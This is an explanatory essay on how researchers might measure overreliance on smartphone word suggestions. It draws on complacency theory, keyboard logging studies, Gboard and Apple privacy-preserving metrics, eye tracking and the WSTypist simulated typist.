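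For example, suppose a writer is unsure how to spell 100 surnames, and the keyboard suggests a different spelling from hers each time. The keyboard is right 80 times and she is right the other 20, but she can't tell which are which. If she accepts every suggestion, she gets 80 names right. If she accepts 80 at random to match the keyboard's accuracy, she gets 68 right on average, 64 from the keyboard and four from her own spellings. Her best policy is to accept them all, even though 20 will be wrong. Those 20 acceptances are overreliance by the usual definition, but by Guo and colleagues' definition she has relied on the keyboard exactly as much as she should.

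The verdict changes if she can recognise the correct spelling by looking carefully. Her best policy is then to accept the 80 right suggestions and reject the 20 wrong ones, which gets all 100 names right. Suppose one writer accepts all 80 right suggestions and 10 of the wrong ones. She gets 90 names right, and she overrelies because she accepts 90 suggestions where a rational person would accept 80. Another writer accepts 80, but 75 are right and five are wrong. She also gets 90 names right, since her own spelling is correct in the 15 cases where she rejects a wrong suggestion. Guo and colleagues call the first writer's shortfall reliance loss and the second's discrimination loss. A warning to accept fewer suggestions might help the first writer, but not the second, who needs to get better at telling the spellings apart.

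This definition is better than the three tests because it lets researchers judge a person by what she could have known. But it is harder to apply to messages, because researchers need to know which word she would have chosen alone, which a phone log rarely shows, and to calculate what a rational person would have done with the same information.

### How much checking is worth doing

The rational decision-maker in that framework takes in all the available information perfectly, without time or effort, while real writers have to spend time reading. Researchers who study people supervising machines have studied this problem for decades under the name "complacency", which roughly means watching an automatic system too little because one assumes it is working.

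Early studies inferred complacency from the failures that operators missed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) describes Neville Moray's objection to this. An operator with several displays can't watch them all constantly, so even the best possible schedule of glances will miss some failures. In the paper's words, complacency "implies under-sampling, not missed signals". Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki showed that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying the optimal behaviour. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article on the aviation safety site Aerossurance, they also thought the label unfair because it blames operators for what may be poor design. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey accepted the main point in their 2010 review of the field, which defines complacency as monitoring less than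 some standard or optimal level, with a visible effect on performance.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to work out such an optimum. In their flight simulator, people steered with a joystick, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. Automation corrected 87.5% of the gauge faults for one group, 56.25% for another, and switched between the two rates for a third. The group with the constant 87.5% rate missed the most failures and, according to eye tracking, looked at the gauges least, which suggests complacency. The researchers then measured how performance on each task suffered when people looked at it less often, and calculated the division of glances that would reduce overall performance least. Measured against this optimum, the 87.5% group divided its attention less efficiently, but it improved with practice. Its monitoring should have become worse if growing confidence in the automation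 had been making people careless.

The calculation also had an odd result, that the optimal division of glances was the same whether the automation was reliable or not. This is probably due at least in part to the way the model counts costs. Missing every failure costs the same whether there are many failures or few. For a keyboard the number of errors clearly matters, and a simpler rule takes it into account. If one check takes time *c* and an uncaught error costs *L*, checking is worthwhile when

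*q* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / *q*

Suppose a check takes half a second. Kate's keyboard is wrong 20% of the time, so she should check if an error would take her more than 2.5 seconds to sort out. Almost any misunderstanding takes longer than that to clear up. Leo's keyboard is wrong 0.6% of the time, so checking saves him time only if an error would take more than 83 seconds to sort out. If he is chatting with a friend who can easily guess what he meant, he is wasting his time by checking. Their logs are the same, even though Kate checks too little and Leo may well check too much.

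Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that low verification combined with high reliance may signal overreliance, even when the usual measures look fine. That signal would be correct for Kate, but it would be a false alarm for someone with Leo's keyboard who sends casual messages without rereading them.

The rule treats a check as all or nothing, whereas Huang and colleagues let people choose how much effort to make. The worker weighs the chance of an error, the chance of detecting it and the net benefit of fixing it against the cost of the effort. With the detection curve above, suppose that full effort costs one unit and that catching an error is worth 10 units after the trouble of retyping the word. The gain from checking is then

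10*q*(1 − *e*^(−*αs*)) − *s*

For a writer with skill *α* = 2 and a keyboard that is wrong 20% of the time, the optimal effort is about 0.69, which catches 75% of the errors and misses the rest. If the error rate falls to 5%, her optimal effort is zero. It is also zero at the original 20% for someone with a quarter of her skill, because that person's checks catch too few errors to justify the effort. The model assumes that no one is lazy, biased or mistaken about the system, so both missed errors and a complete lack of checking can result from a sensible decision.

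The same model gives another reason to doubt that acceptance measures trust. A worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks she hands to the AI, so she usually does best by handing over all of them or none. Getting slightly better at spotting errors can move her from none to all. A writer like this could suddenly start accepting most suggestions even though her opinion of the keyboard hasn't changed.

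Checking a suggestion must also take little effort compared with typing the word. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI tools in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even if people review all of its output, provided that reviewing takes much less work than producing it, but not if reviewing takes nearly as much. On a phone, a writer can save time by checking "congratulations", which takes a moment to read and 15 keystrokes to type. She gains nothing by checking "at" and may as well type it.

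The hardest part of the standard is *L*, the loss from an error, and the writer isn't the only one who bears it. If she means "seven" but accepts "six", her friend waits at the station for an hour. Huang and colleagues study a version of this in workplaces, where the employee decides how much to check and the employer bears much of the loss. An employee can be rational by her own standard and still check less than her employer wants. The sensible amount of checking for a text message is likewise higher if the standard includes the friend's hour.

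It also matters whether the writer knows the risk. The Aerossurance article describes a 2012 paper in which the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing "complacency" with two ideas, the perception of risk and the tolerance of it. One person sends the wrong hour because she believes the keyboard never makes that mistake, while another knows that it sometimes does and decides that a quick message is worth the chance. Neither deletes the accepted word, so the log looks the same for both. Telling the first person how often the keyboard is wrong might change what she does, but the second has already taken that into account.

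## Logs of everyday phone typing

Several research groups have recorded how people type on their own phones in daily life. They measured how often people use suggestions and how often they delete text, but the published figures don't show how often people later delete the suggestions they accepted. This rate is therefore missing for the 37.3% acceptance share from 2016.

### Where the 37.3% comes from

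*A Need-finding Study for Understanding Text Entry in Smartphone App Usage* (Li and Myers, 2021) followed 17 Android users for about two weeks in February and March 2016. The participants were recruited from Carnegie Mellon University, and their average age was 25. Each installed an app that used Android's accessibility service, which lets one app observe what happens in others. The app recorded taps, keystrokes, pastes and changes to text fields, but skipped password fields and any apps the participant excluded.

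The log contained 476,322 entered characters, which Li and Myers divided into three groups:

| Means of entry | Events | Characters | Share of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 285,772 | 285,772 | 60.0% |
| Completion or suggestion | 25,439 | 177,870 | 37.3% |
| Pasting | 158 | 12,730 | 2.7% |

(The three character counts add up to 50 more than the total, too few to affect the percentages.) Each completion added about seven characters, so completions supplied more than a third of the text even though they made up only 8% of the entry events. Excluding pastes from the denominator raises the acceptance share slightly, to 38.4%.

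The figure pools data from all 17 people. The five who wrote the most entered about 50,000 characters each, together more than half of the total, so the figure mostly reflects their habits. The average of the 17 individual shares could be quite different.

"Completion" also includes text filled in outside the suggestion strip. In many apps, the address bar or recipient field also works as a search box, so the app can fill in a name after a person types part of it. Most participants told Li and Myers that they seldom typed web addresses, email addresses or phone numbers in full. Accepting a completed web address is a kind of reliance, but it is quite different from accepting suggested words in a message.

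But addresses and searches can explain only part of the 37.3%, because instant messaging and SMS apps accounted for 81% of all characters. Even if completion had supplied every character entered in other apps, it would still have supplied about 23% of the text in the messaging apps.

Gesture typing could be a bigger problem. When someone slides a finger across the keys instead of tapping them, a whole word appears at once, and software that monitors only the text field could easily mistake it for a completion. Li and Myers don't categorize gesture typing separately. Completions averaged seven characters, while the average word in the log had only five letters. A suggestion that finishes a half-typed word should add fewer than five, so the higher average is consistent with some gesture-typed words being counted as completions. But people may also accept suggestions mainly for long words.

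The log also contains 51,534 deletions, which made up 12.8% of the 401,875 text-editing events. Li and Myers didn't trace where the deleted text came from, so the later deletion rate could fall anywhere in a wide range. If each deletion removed one character, the rate was between zero, if people deleted only letters they had typed, and 29% (51,534 / 177,870), if they deleted only accepted text. The true upper limit is higher because a person can select a whole word and delete it at once.

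Another 38,972 events, almost a tenth of the total, were neither additions nor deletions. They were presumably replacements, which Li and Myers also count as text-editing events. Some may be autocorrect changing "sux" to "six", and others may be a writer replacing one accepted word with another, which ought to count as a later deletion. The study is compatible with both a later deletion rate near zero, which would be a warning sign under the proposed measure, and a rate of 29%, which would suggest careful checking.

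### Keyboards built for research

Software inside the keyboard can distinguish a tap on the suggestion strip from a gesture or a browser's completion. ResearchIME, Buschek and colleagues' keyboard, made this distinction for 30 people, mostly students, over three weeks. They accepted 13,682 suggestions, and the average participant accepted one for every 63 keystrokes. Li and Myers's log had a completion for about every 13 keystrokes. If each accepted suggestion on ResearchIME also added seven characters, the acceptance share would be about 10%, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure.

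Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two logs count. ResearchIME recorded gestures separately and stopped recording in fields for names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Its users also had to switch to a keyboard that started with a standard dictionary and hadn't learned their vocabulary, which probably made its suggestions less useful.

The differences between people were just as large. The heaviest user of suggestions accepted one every 11 keystrokes and was also the slowest typist in the study. This person typed 15.6 words per minute on the keys alone, but reached 34.5 when Buschek and colleagues included the accepted words. Someone who types that slowly has reason to accept suggestions just to save time, whatever they think of the keyboard. Acceptance also varied by app, with participants accepting 1.6 suggestions per 100 keystrokes in messengers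 but almost none in map and transport apps. Buschek and colleagues suggest that this is because the dictionary often lacks place names and these apps offer their own suggestions.

The log allows a rough estimate of how long people had to check a suggestion. Buschek and colleagues divided the characters in the accepted words by the time between the previous keystroke and the tap, which gave an average speed of 75.6 words per minute. At that speed, with five characters counted as a word, a six-letter suggestion took just under a second, while ordinary keystrokes came about 0.37 seconds apart. The extra half-second or so is enough to read a short word, but people spent some of it finding the suggestion strip and moving a thumb to it. The figure also leaves out looks at the strip that didn't end in a tap, which are frequent according to the gaze studies cited in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage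 in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*.

In *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour*, Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues (2018) used a keyboard with a suggestion strip but no autocorrect, which removed one complication. Twelve people aged 25 to 35 used it for 28 days. The analysis covers only messaging, email and social media apps, where the participants had 1,629 typing sessions averaging 21 seconds each.

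| Study | Suggestions accepted | Autocorrect | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Myers | One per 13 keystrokes | No separate count | 12.8% of editing events |
| Buschek and colleagues | One per 63 keystrokes | 16 of 30 people used it | 8.9% of keystrokes |
| Komninos and colleagues | One per 38 keystrokes | Off | 20.3% of keystrokes |

Autocorrect doesn't explain the differences in deletion in any simple way. In Buschek and colleagues' study, the delete key made up 11% of keystrokes for people who used autocorrect and 6% for those who didn't. The researchers take this as support for participants' complaints that autocorrect was often wrong, but people who hit many wrong keys may also be more likely to leave it on. The highest of the three deletion rates, however, comes from the study in which nobody had autocorrect.

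Komninos and colleagues found that most corrections were short and quick. Of the runs of consecutive backspaces, 35% were a single press and 83% were five or fewer. In these short runs, the first backspace came an average of 0.85 seconds after the previous key. Deleting a seven-letter word and its space would take eight presses, so most runs were too short to remove a long accepted word, though some may have removed the end of one. The keyboard counted suggestions per session but didn't record when the writer accepted each one, so it's impossible to tell from the log which backspaces changed accepted words.

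The keyboard also ran a spell-checker, which found about two finished words per session that weren't in its dictionary. Komninos and colleagues treat these as mistakes that the writer missed while typing, although some were probably names or slang. A wrong suggestion would rarely appear in this count, because suggested words are normally spelled correctly.

ResearchIME recorded more of the data needed to calculate a later deletion rate. It stored the time of each accepted suggestion and the length of the text after every change. If the text gets shorter immediately after a writer accepts a word, she has probably deleted part of that word. Buschek and colleagues don't report this calculation, but they released their data. The calculation would miss deletions made when a writer returns to the word later, because the text's length doesn't show where she deleted something. It could still give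 a rough estimate for the first few seconds of the retention curve.

### Suggestions as long as a message

These three studies took place when phones mostly suggested single words. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested suggestions of whole messages in *Investigating Context-Aware Collaborative Text Entry on Smartphones using Large Language Models* (2025). For seven days, 36 students at a Chinese university used CATIA, an assistant that wrote text with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

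The user held down a floating button to get suggestions. CATIA then read the text on the screen, along with the time, the location and other information from the phone, and offered up to four suggestions. The user could choose one, edit it, or request new ones with an instruction such as "Be funnier". Pressing a confirm button copied the result into the app.

The researchers collected 2,505 records. In 82.4% of them, the user chose a suggestion and made no manual edits, and in 75.6% the chosen suggestion came from the first set that CATIA offered. These figures aren't comparable with acceptance rates for single words, which are all far lower. Participants asked for each set of suggestions, presumably when they expected to find them useful, and the researchers reminded them daily to use the system. The researchers also deleted the data from cancelled sessions, so the records exclude cases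 where a user disliked all four texts, closed the panel and typed their own reply.

The study doesn't provide a later deletion rate either. Participants edited the text in CATIA's panel before it entered the message, and the session ended when they confirmed. If a user then deleted half of the text in the messaging app, the record would still show an unedited suggestion.

An average retention of around 90% can hide a mixture of untouched messages and heavily rewritten ones. Across all 2,099 chat messages, edits averaged 2.1 characters in messages about 22 characters long. But participants left 1,713 of those messages unchanged, so the other 386 changed by an average of about 11 characters, or half the length of a typical message.

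The size of an edit also does not show how wrong the suggestion was. Chen and colleagues classified 52% of the 442 edited texts as good suggestions that needed minor changes, 36% as partly reusable and 12% as needing extensive changes. In one of the partly reusable texts, the user swapped "young" and "old" in a joke about having the mindset of one and the lifestyle of the other, reversing its meaning with a few keystrokes. Another user reworded a whole message about going to sleep but kept its meaning. Judged by deletion rate, the second suggestion would seem much worse than the first.

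A follow-up test gives some reason to doubt that participants wanted every text they left unedited. Chen and colleagues ran several models on 58 of the recorded situations and asked the original participants to choose the best suggestion from each model, or none. Participants found an acceptable suggestion from GPT-4 Turbo in 60.3% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the first set of suggestions in daily use. People may be less demanding when they are busy than when a researcher asks for a judgement. But participants could see the text they had originally confirmed, which may have made other wordings look worse. With only 58 cases, the margin of error is also about 13 percentage points.

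Long suggestions also make it harder to tell when a suggestion is wrong. One participant, replying to a notice about an event, saw a suggested reply asking for the address and only then realised that they didn't know where the event was. Two others sometimes had no reply in mind until CATIA suggested one. These writers had no definite reply in mind to compare with the suggestion, so almost any polite reply might have seemed right.

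### What keyboard makers measure

Google uses acceptance and correction to decide whether a new language model improves its keyboard. It runs A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe the main measures:

- The picked rate is the acceptance rate for predictions.
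- Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the word the user finally enters, whether or not the user tapped the prediction.
- The Word Modified Ratio is the broader version, which also counts words changed during typing.
- Typing speed is the number of words entered per minute.

The probability model lacked the fraction of suggestions that are wrong, and accuracy doesn't reliably supply it because it is calculated as if the final word were always the one the writer wanted. If a writer means "seven", accepts "six" and doesn't notice, the prediction counts as accurate. Unnoticed errors, which matter most for overreliance, therefore raise the accuracy score.

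In Germany, a new model for predicting the next word raised accuracy by 12.5% and the picked rate by 8.3%, compared with an older model based on short sequences of words. The two measures moved in opposite directions in American English, where accuracy rose by 0.11% and the picked rate fell by 0.39%, though changes this small may be noise.

Xu and colleagues list seven tests of models that rank the candidates while a word is still incomplete. In these tests, the Word Modified Ratio fell by 0.7% to 2.0% and typing speed rose by 0.3% to 0.8%. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a similar result after Google expanded the keyboard's Spanish vocabulary with help from the Real Academia Española, which maintains the standard Spanish dictionary. People typed faster and changed fewer words after entering them.

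Google counts fewer changes as an improvement, but under the proposed measure they would count as a sign that people had stopped checking. Google's interpretation is more convincing in an A/B test, because people with the old and new models should have similar checking habits on average. Even then, a new model could lower the ratio by replacing obvious errors with ones that are harder to spot. The rise in typing speed doesn't rule this out, since a writer who misses an error doesn't stop to fix it. The ratio also covers typed and accepted words together, so better autocorrect could lower it even if people used suggestions as before.

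Apple has found direct evidence of accidental taps. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (Apple, 2017) describes a system that collects frequently typed words missing from the phone's dictionary. Along with slang such as "wyd" and "bruh", the system found "lov", "th" and "kno", which are ordinary words without their last letter. The left-most cell of the prediction strip shows exactly what the user has typed so far. If she types "lov" and accidentally hits this cell instead of the "e" key, the phone adds a space after the unfinished word.

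A log would count this accidental tap as an accepted suggestion. The tap barely affects the acceptance share, because it adds only a space, but it counts in full towards the acceptance rate. If the writer notices the mistake and deletes the space, she has deleted everything the suggestion added. Apple doesn't report how often this happens or how often people correct it, but it was common enough to show up in a system that reports only words above a minimum frequency.

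### What privacy rules leave out

Tracing a deletion to an accepted suggestion requires a detailed record of how someone wrote a message. In an online survey of 349 people by Buschek and colleagues, almost everyone considered a keyboard that logged everything a violation of their privacy. The researchers' own keyboard, ResearchIME, therefore stored the actual letters only for random sequences of three characters, which left about a fifth of all keystrokes readable. That was too little text for them to measure error rates.

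Apple's system for finding new words protects users in a different way. It works only for people who agree to share data, and it adds random noise on the phone before sending anything. In the basic version, the phone converts a word or emoji into a row of zeros with a single one, then flips each digit with probability

1 / (*e*^(*ε*/2) + 1)

where a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. Apple set *ε* to 4 for emojis, so each digit had about a 12% chance of flipping. One record reveals little about its sender, but the noise averages out over many people and Apple can estimate which emojis or words are popular.

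The phone sends only a random sample of these records, without a device identifier or the time of the event, and the server discards any link between records from the same person. The system can therefore show that many people type "lov", but not whether any of them went back to add the "e". Even if Apple collected accepted suggestions and deletions this way, nobody could match a deletion to the suggestion it removed.

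Outside researchers can get somewhat richer data through SensorKit, Apple's framework for studies using iPhone sensors. They must first submit a research proposal to Apple, according to the developer guide *Getting Started, Development*, and participants must give permission. The measures listed in Apple's documentation include total taps, deletions, words, altered words and emojis. An Apple engineer explains in *SensorKit keyboard sensor data collection range* that the sensor covers typing in every app but does not reveal which app was in use. Researchers can find the app's category by comparing the data with other records.

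Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, used SensorKit to study fatigue in 366 newly qualified doctors in the United States. They analysed 45,042 typing sessions from two months in 2023. The data left out the words and grouped typing into half-hour blocks. The researchers could divide total deletions by total taps for each block, but they couldn't tell whether a doctor had deleted a typed letter or an accepted word.

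The average doctor's deletion rate was 7.3%, with individual averages from 1% to 25%. Typing speed peaked about seven and a half hours after waking and then fell, but the deletion rate hardly changed, even after many hours without sleep. Fang and colleagues suggest that people delete text to improve it as well as to correct mistakes, and that autocorrect distorts the rate. Another possibility is that tired doctors made more errors but noticed fewer of them, and the two effects cancelled out. Under either explanation, the deletion rate is a doubtful measure of how carefully people check what they type.

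*Cyberoception* (2025), a phone study of emotion, has a similar limitation. It counts presses of the delete key as a stand-in for typing errors, and notes that autocorrect and predictive text may make the count less accurate.

Privacy protection doesn't have to rule out a later deletion rate. The phone could tag the characters itself and, for each accepted suggestion, record only whether the writer deleted any of it before sending. It could then flip that yes or no with a known probability, much as Apple does with emojis. Suppose writers delete part of 5% of accepted suggestions and the phone flips 12% of the answers. The server would receive "yes" for 0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12, or 15.8%. Anyone who knows the flipping probability *p* can recover the true rate from the reported one:

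true rate = (reported rate − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*) = (0.158 − 0.12) / 0.76 = 5%

With enough users, this would give a reliable average without exposing anyone's messages. But Apple or Google would have to build it into their own keyboards, because researchers who supply a replacement keyboard can study only the people willing to install it.

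## Eye tracking and simulations of how people check suggestions

Measuring how often people look at a suggestion without accepting it requires eye tracking. In *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, Li and Feit (2025) tracked the eyes of 27 people who used word suggestions every day. The participants copied sentences and composed new text, using their own phones and keyboards.

### Words that people check but don't pick

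Li and Feit found a "failure" rate of 68%, meaning that participants picked nothing for 68% of the words during which they looked at the suggestion list. On average, they looked and picked a suggestion for 18% of all the words they entered, and looked without picking one for another 38%. They therefore looked at the list during 56% of words, and 38 / 56 is 68%.

Screen recordings showed which suggestions were available at the time. Li and Feit attribute only about half of the failures to the algorithm, presumably because the right word was missing or came too late. In 43.6% of cases, the participant looked at the right word but still typed it by hand. This must be a percentage of the failures. If it were a percentage of all the words for which participants looked at the suggestions, it would cover 24 words in 100, and adding the 19 or so attributed to the algorithm would give more than the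 38 failures.

For 100 words by an average participant, the results come to roughly this:

| What the writer did | Words | What a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the list and picked a suggestion | 18 | Accepted |
| Looked without picking, because of the algorithm | 19 | Typed |
| Looked at the right word but typed it by hand | 17 | Typed |
| Looked without picking, for another reason | 2 | Typed |
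| Didn't look at the list | 44 | Typed, unless she tapped without looking |

She checked the list during 38 of the words she typed, but the log would look the same if she had ignored it for all of them. For about 19 of those 38, the keyboard probably hadn't offered the word she wanted, so she was right to leave the list alone. Li and Feit's "failures" therefore include successful checks, in which the writer saw that the suggestions were wrong and didn't use them.

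The 17 words that she saw suggested but typed out anyway look more like underreliance, but some of these decisions were probably sensible. Li and Feit found that picking a suggestion can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. A writer who notices "station" after typing "stati" has only two letters left, so finishing the word may be quicker.

Some people look at the suggestion list only to see how a difficult word is spelled, then type the word themselves. *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion* (2014) found similar behavior in web search, where people looked for spelling support among the suggested searches. A writer who copies a spelling this way relies on the keyboard without accepting a suggestion, so her acceptance share doesn't include that reliance. If the suggested spelling is wrong, the log will record the error as her own typing.

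Some of the wasted looks came too early. On average, participants first looked at the list after typing about 40% of a word. In a suggestion system the researchers later built to resemble commercial keyboards, the right word appeared after about 54%. Li and Feit conclude that people's checking is poorly matched to the algorithm's performance and slows their typing.

### Equal looking, unequal acceptance

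Eye tracking also shows that people can accept very different amounts of text while checking the list equally often. Of the 27 participants, 18 used autocorrect and nine did not:

| Share of words | With autocorrect | Without autocorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Looked and picked a suggestion | 15% | 23% |
| Looked without picking | 41% | 33% |
| Looked at the list at all | 56% | 56% |

People without autocorrect picked suggestions for about 50% more words than people with it, so the proposed measure would rate them as trusting suggestions more. More likely, they used suggestions to fix typing errors that autocorrect would otherwise have fixed. The groups are small and the participants chose their own settings, so other differences between the groups may also matter.

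How people held the phone was associated with a similar difference. They picked suggestions for 23% of words when typing with one finger and 13% with two thumbs. The bus passenger with one hand on the rail would have a higher acceptance share than when she types with two thumbs on her sofa, even if her opinion of the keyboard didn't change.

Eye tracking can show that a writer looked at "station" before tapping it, but not whether she judged it. She may have looked only to aim her thumb, or she may have read the first few letters and assumed the rest. The probability model's *a* therefore remains unknown.

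It is even harder to tell whether people reread the words they accept. Participants spent 20% of their viewing time on the suggestion list and 36% on the keyboard, which leaves up to 44% for the message. That is plenty of time for rereading, but it includes looks at words they had typed by hand. To measure rereading, researchers would have to record whether the writer looked back at each accepted word before finishing. The eye tracker would also have to be precise enough to tell neighbouring words apart on a small screen.

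Participants may have been far from thorough in rereading their text, since about 4% of its characters were left wrong. They pressed Backspace about eight times per 100 characters. In an earlier dataset of people typing on phones without suggestions or autocorrect, fewer than 1% of characters were left wrong, and people pressed Backspace 18 times per 100 characters. This difference would fit with keyboard assistance making people careless, but the two datasets come from different people and tasks, and autocorrect removes some errors without Backspace. The 4% also covers both typed and accepted text, so it doesn't show how many errors came from suggestions.

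### A simulated typist

Moray and Inagaki's test for complacency requires a standard of optimal behaviour, and Li and Feit's second study, *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, may provide one for typing. The study presents WSTypist, a program that learns by trial and error how to divide its attention while typing, with limits on sight, memory and finger control similar to a person's.

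The program, or agent, enters one word at a time. At each step it chooses where to look (the keyboard, the suggestion list or the text field), how fast to type, and whether its finger types the next letter, presses Backspace, picks a suggestion or does nothing. Moving its gaze between areas takes 200 milliseconds. It can find out whether the right word is on the list only by looking there, and it can miss the word if it looks too briefly.

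The agent's memory of what it has typed fades. Its certainty is

certainty = *e*^(−*mt*)

where *t* is the time since it last looked at the text field and *m* describes how quickly it forgets. Looking at the text field brings certainty back to 1. The agent can also be wrong about how to spell a word, in which case finding the word on the list gives it the correct spelling.

At the end of each word, the agent receives a reward:

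reward = accuracy − time per letter + bonus for picking a suggestion

*R* = (1 − *E*^*β*) − *γ* × *T* / *n* + *B* × *I*

*E* is the error rate in the finished word, *T* is the time it took, and *n* is its number of letters. *I* is 1 if the agent picked a suggestion and 0 if it didn't, and *B* is the size of the bonus. The constants *β* and *γ* set how much errors and time matter.

The bonus can make the agent pick a suggestion even when typing would be faster. Suppose *γ* is 1 when time is in seconds, and *B* is 0.6, which is within the range the researchers used. The agent gets a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for typing a six-letter word correctly in 1.8 seconds, but 1 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for finding and picking the same word in 3 seconds.

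Li and Feit added the bonus because people seem to care about more than speed and accuracy. Some like typing less, and some may find it satisfying when the keyboard offers the word they expected. The researchers call *B* "Suggestion Reliance". The reward has no term for trust, which they list among the psychological factors that future versions might include.

### How closely the agents resemble people

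The researchers adjusted five settings until the agents' behaviour was as close as possible to the participants'. The settings covered memory, vision, finger accuracy, spelling and the bonus. They then tried removing the bonus:

| | People | Agents | Agents without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked and picked a suggestion | 18% | 19% | 7% |
| Looked without picking | 38% | 41% | 20% |
| Viewing time on the suggestion list | 20% | 17% | 8% |
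| Characters left wrong | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Words per minute | 42.7 | 38.4 | 39.3 |

The full agents come close to the human averages, partly because the researchers fitted them to those averages. The researchers also stress that every result is within one standard deviation of the human average, but this is an easy test when people differ so much. For picked suggestions, the standard deviation is 11 percentage points, so anything from 7% to 29% would pass. Even the agents without the bonus just reach that range, although for looks without a pick they are well over one standard deviation from the human average.

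A better sign is that the agents, like people, picked suggestions most often for words of up to about six letters. For longer words, both picked fewer suggestions and more often looked at them without finding the right word, because the algorithm more often failed to offer it.

The agents without the bonus come closest here to Moray and Inagaki's optimum, since they try only to be fast and accurate. They pick suggestions for 7% of words, and type slightly faster than the full agents but leave slightly more errors. Li and Feit point out that without the bonus, an agent has much more trouble discovering efficient ways to use suggestions. The 7% may therefore reflect the agents' poor learning rather than how often a good typist should accept suggestions, so it doesn't establish that people use suggestions more than speed and accuracy justify.

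The results also depend on details of the simulation. Agents without the bonus looked at the list in vain for 2% of words in an earlier version of the paper and 20% in the revised version. The earlier version also included an agent that knew every spelling, and its fruitless looks fell from 36% of words to 19%. This drop fits the idea that people often check the list for spelling, but it would be more convincing if it held in both versions.

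### When suggestions become more accurate

Li and Feit used the simulation to test whether a more accurate keyboard would reduce fruitless looking. They had four agents that resembled the average participant continue learning on keyboards with accuracies from 20% to 80%, where accuracy is the chance that the right word appears on the list before the typist finishes it. Commercial keyboards typically reach between 45% and 80%.

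The agents picked more suggestions as accuracy rose, but they also more often looked at the list without picking anything. At 80% accuracy, the extra looking slowed their typing. The researchers conclude that 60–70% accuracy is the best compromise and warn that higher accuracy may lead to overreliance.

Better suggestions can produce more failed checks if they lead people to check more often. Suppose a writer checks the suggestions for 30 words in 100 and finds the word she wants half the time, so 15 checks fail. With a better keyboard, she finds the right word 60% of the time, which encourages her to check for 50 words in 100. Each check is more likely to succeed, but 20 now fail.

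The slowdown may not happen with people. In the simulation it disappeared at 100% accuracy, where the agents almost always found the word and typed clearly faster. Roy and colleagues found in an experiment that very accurate suggestions speed up people's typing too. The bonus may also cause some of the slowdown, because an agent at 80% accuracy can lose time and still earn a higher reward by collecting the bonus more often. Repeating the test without the bonus would show how much of the slowdown remains.

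### Wasted attention and accepted errors

Li and Feit use "overreliance" to mean that the agent looks at the suggestion list so often that it loses time. Accepting wrong text is a different kind of overreliance, and a person can show either kind without the other.

Suppose a writer reads all three suggestions during every word and picks only correct ones. She types slowly but sends no errors. Her friend rarely looks at the suggestions, but when he does, he taps the middle word at once, and he tells someone to meet him at seven when he means six. Advice to spend less time on the suggestions would help her type faster, but it could lead him to accept more wrong words if he responded by reading even less before tapping.

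A better keyboard can also affect the two problems differently. The simulated typists looked at the list more when it became more accurate, whereas Lee and See's operators may watch a machine less when they trust it. These findings are compatible because operators watch a machine to catch its errors, while typists mostly look at the list to find a word they can use. A typist could look at the list more often and still examine each word less carefully.

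WSTypist can't show whether that happens because its agent always has a target word. The researchers describe the bonus as a reward for picking a suggestion that matches this word. "Seven" can't mislead an agent whose target is "six" the way it might mislead a person who hasn't checked the timetable. A suggestion also can't give the agent an idea for what to say, though suggestions did this for some people who used CATIA.

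### Separating preference from acceptance

The simulation is more useful for testing the claim that a high acceptance share shows trust. A researcher can change the keyboard while keeping an agent's preferences the same, which is very difficult with people. In one test, Li and Feit moved the top suggestion from the list into the text field, much like the grey words on an iPhone. The share of words the agents picked from suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, and then to 26% when a shortcut made picking as quick as an ordinary keystroke.

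Another test changed only how the keyboard ranked suggestions. Agents picked suggestions for 22% of words when the keyboard favoured longer words, compared with 15% when it favoured shorter ones, although overall accuracy was nearly the same. Longer suggestions save more typing, so checking and tapping them is more often worthwhile. The acceptance share would rise even more than the number of picks, because each accepted word would add more characters.

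These results show that acceptance can change substantially without any change in preference, at least for a typist who follows the simulation's rules. They don't show how much real people's acceptance would change, or that people choose suggestions for the same reasons as the agents. A different set of rules might fit the 27 participants equally well. Li and Feit write that simulations can't replace user studies, and the abstract of *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (UIST 2026) claims only that simulations reduce the need for such studies early in the design process.

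The simulation mostly leaves out later deletion. In about 3% of its suggestion use, the agent picks a similar word and edits it, for example changing "long" to "longer". But the simulated task ends as soon as the agent successfully picks a suggestion, so it can't reread "station" at the end of the message and decide that "platform" would be clearer, or notice three words later that it accepted the wrong time. Li and Feit list modeling how people plan and review text as a next step.

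## Typing experiments on why people accept suggestions

Experimenters can give the same person several devices, or give some people better suggestions than others, and count how many suggestions each person accepts, though they can't fix a person's preferences the way Li and Feit fixed their agents'. In most of these experiments, participants copy sentences shown on the screen. They can check every suggestion against the sentence and lose very little by making a mistake, so trust in Lee and See's sense has little effect on whether they accept. If acceptance still varies a lot, the variation must have other causes.

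### Suggestion accuracy and typing speed

Roy and colleagues varied how accurate the suggestions were and how efficiently people could type without them, since either might affect whether people accept a suggestion. Each of their 36 participants copied 20 phrases on a desktop or laptop computer, 20 on a tablet and 20 on a phone that they had to hold and type on with one hand.

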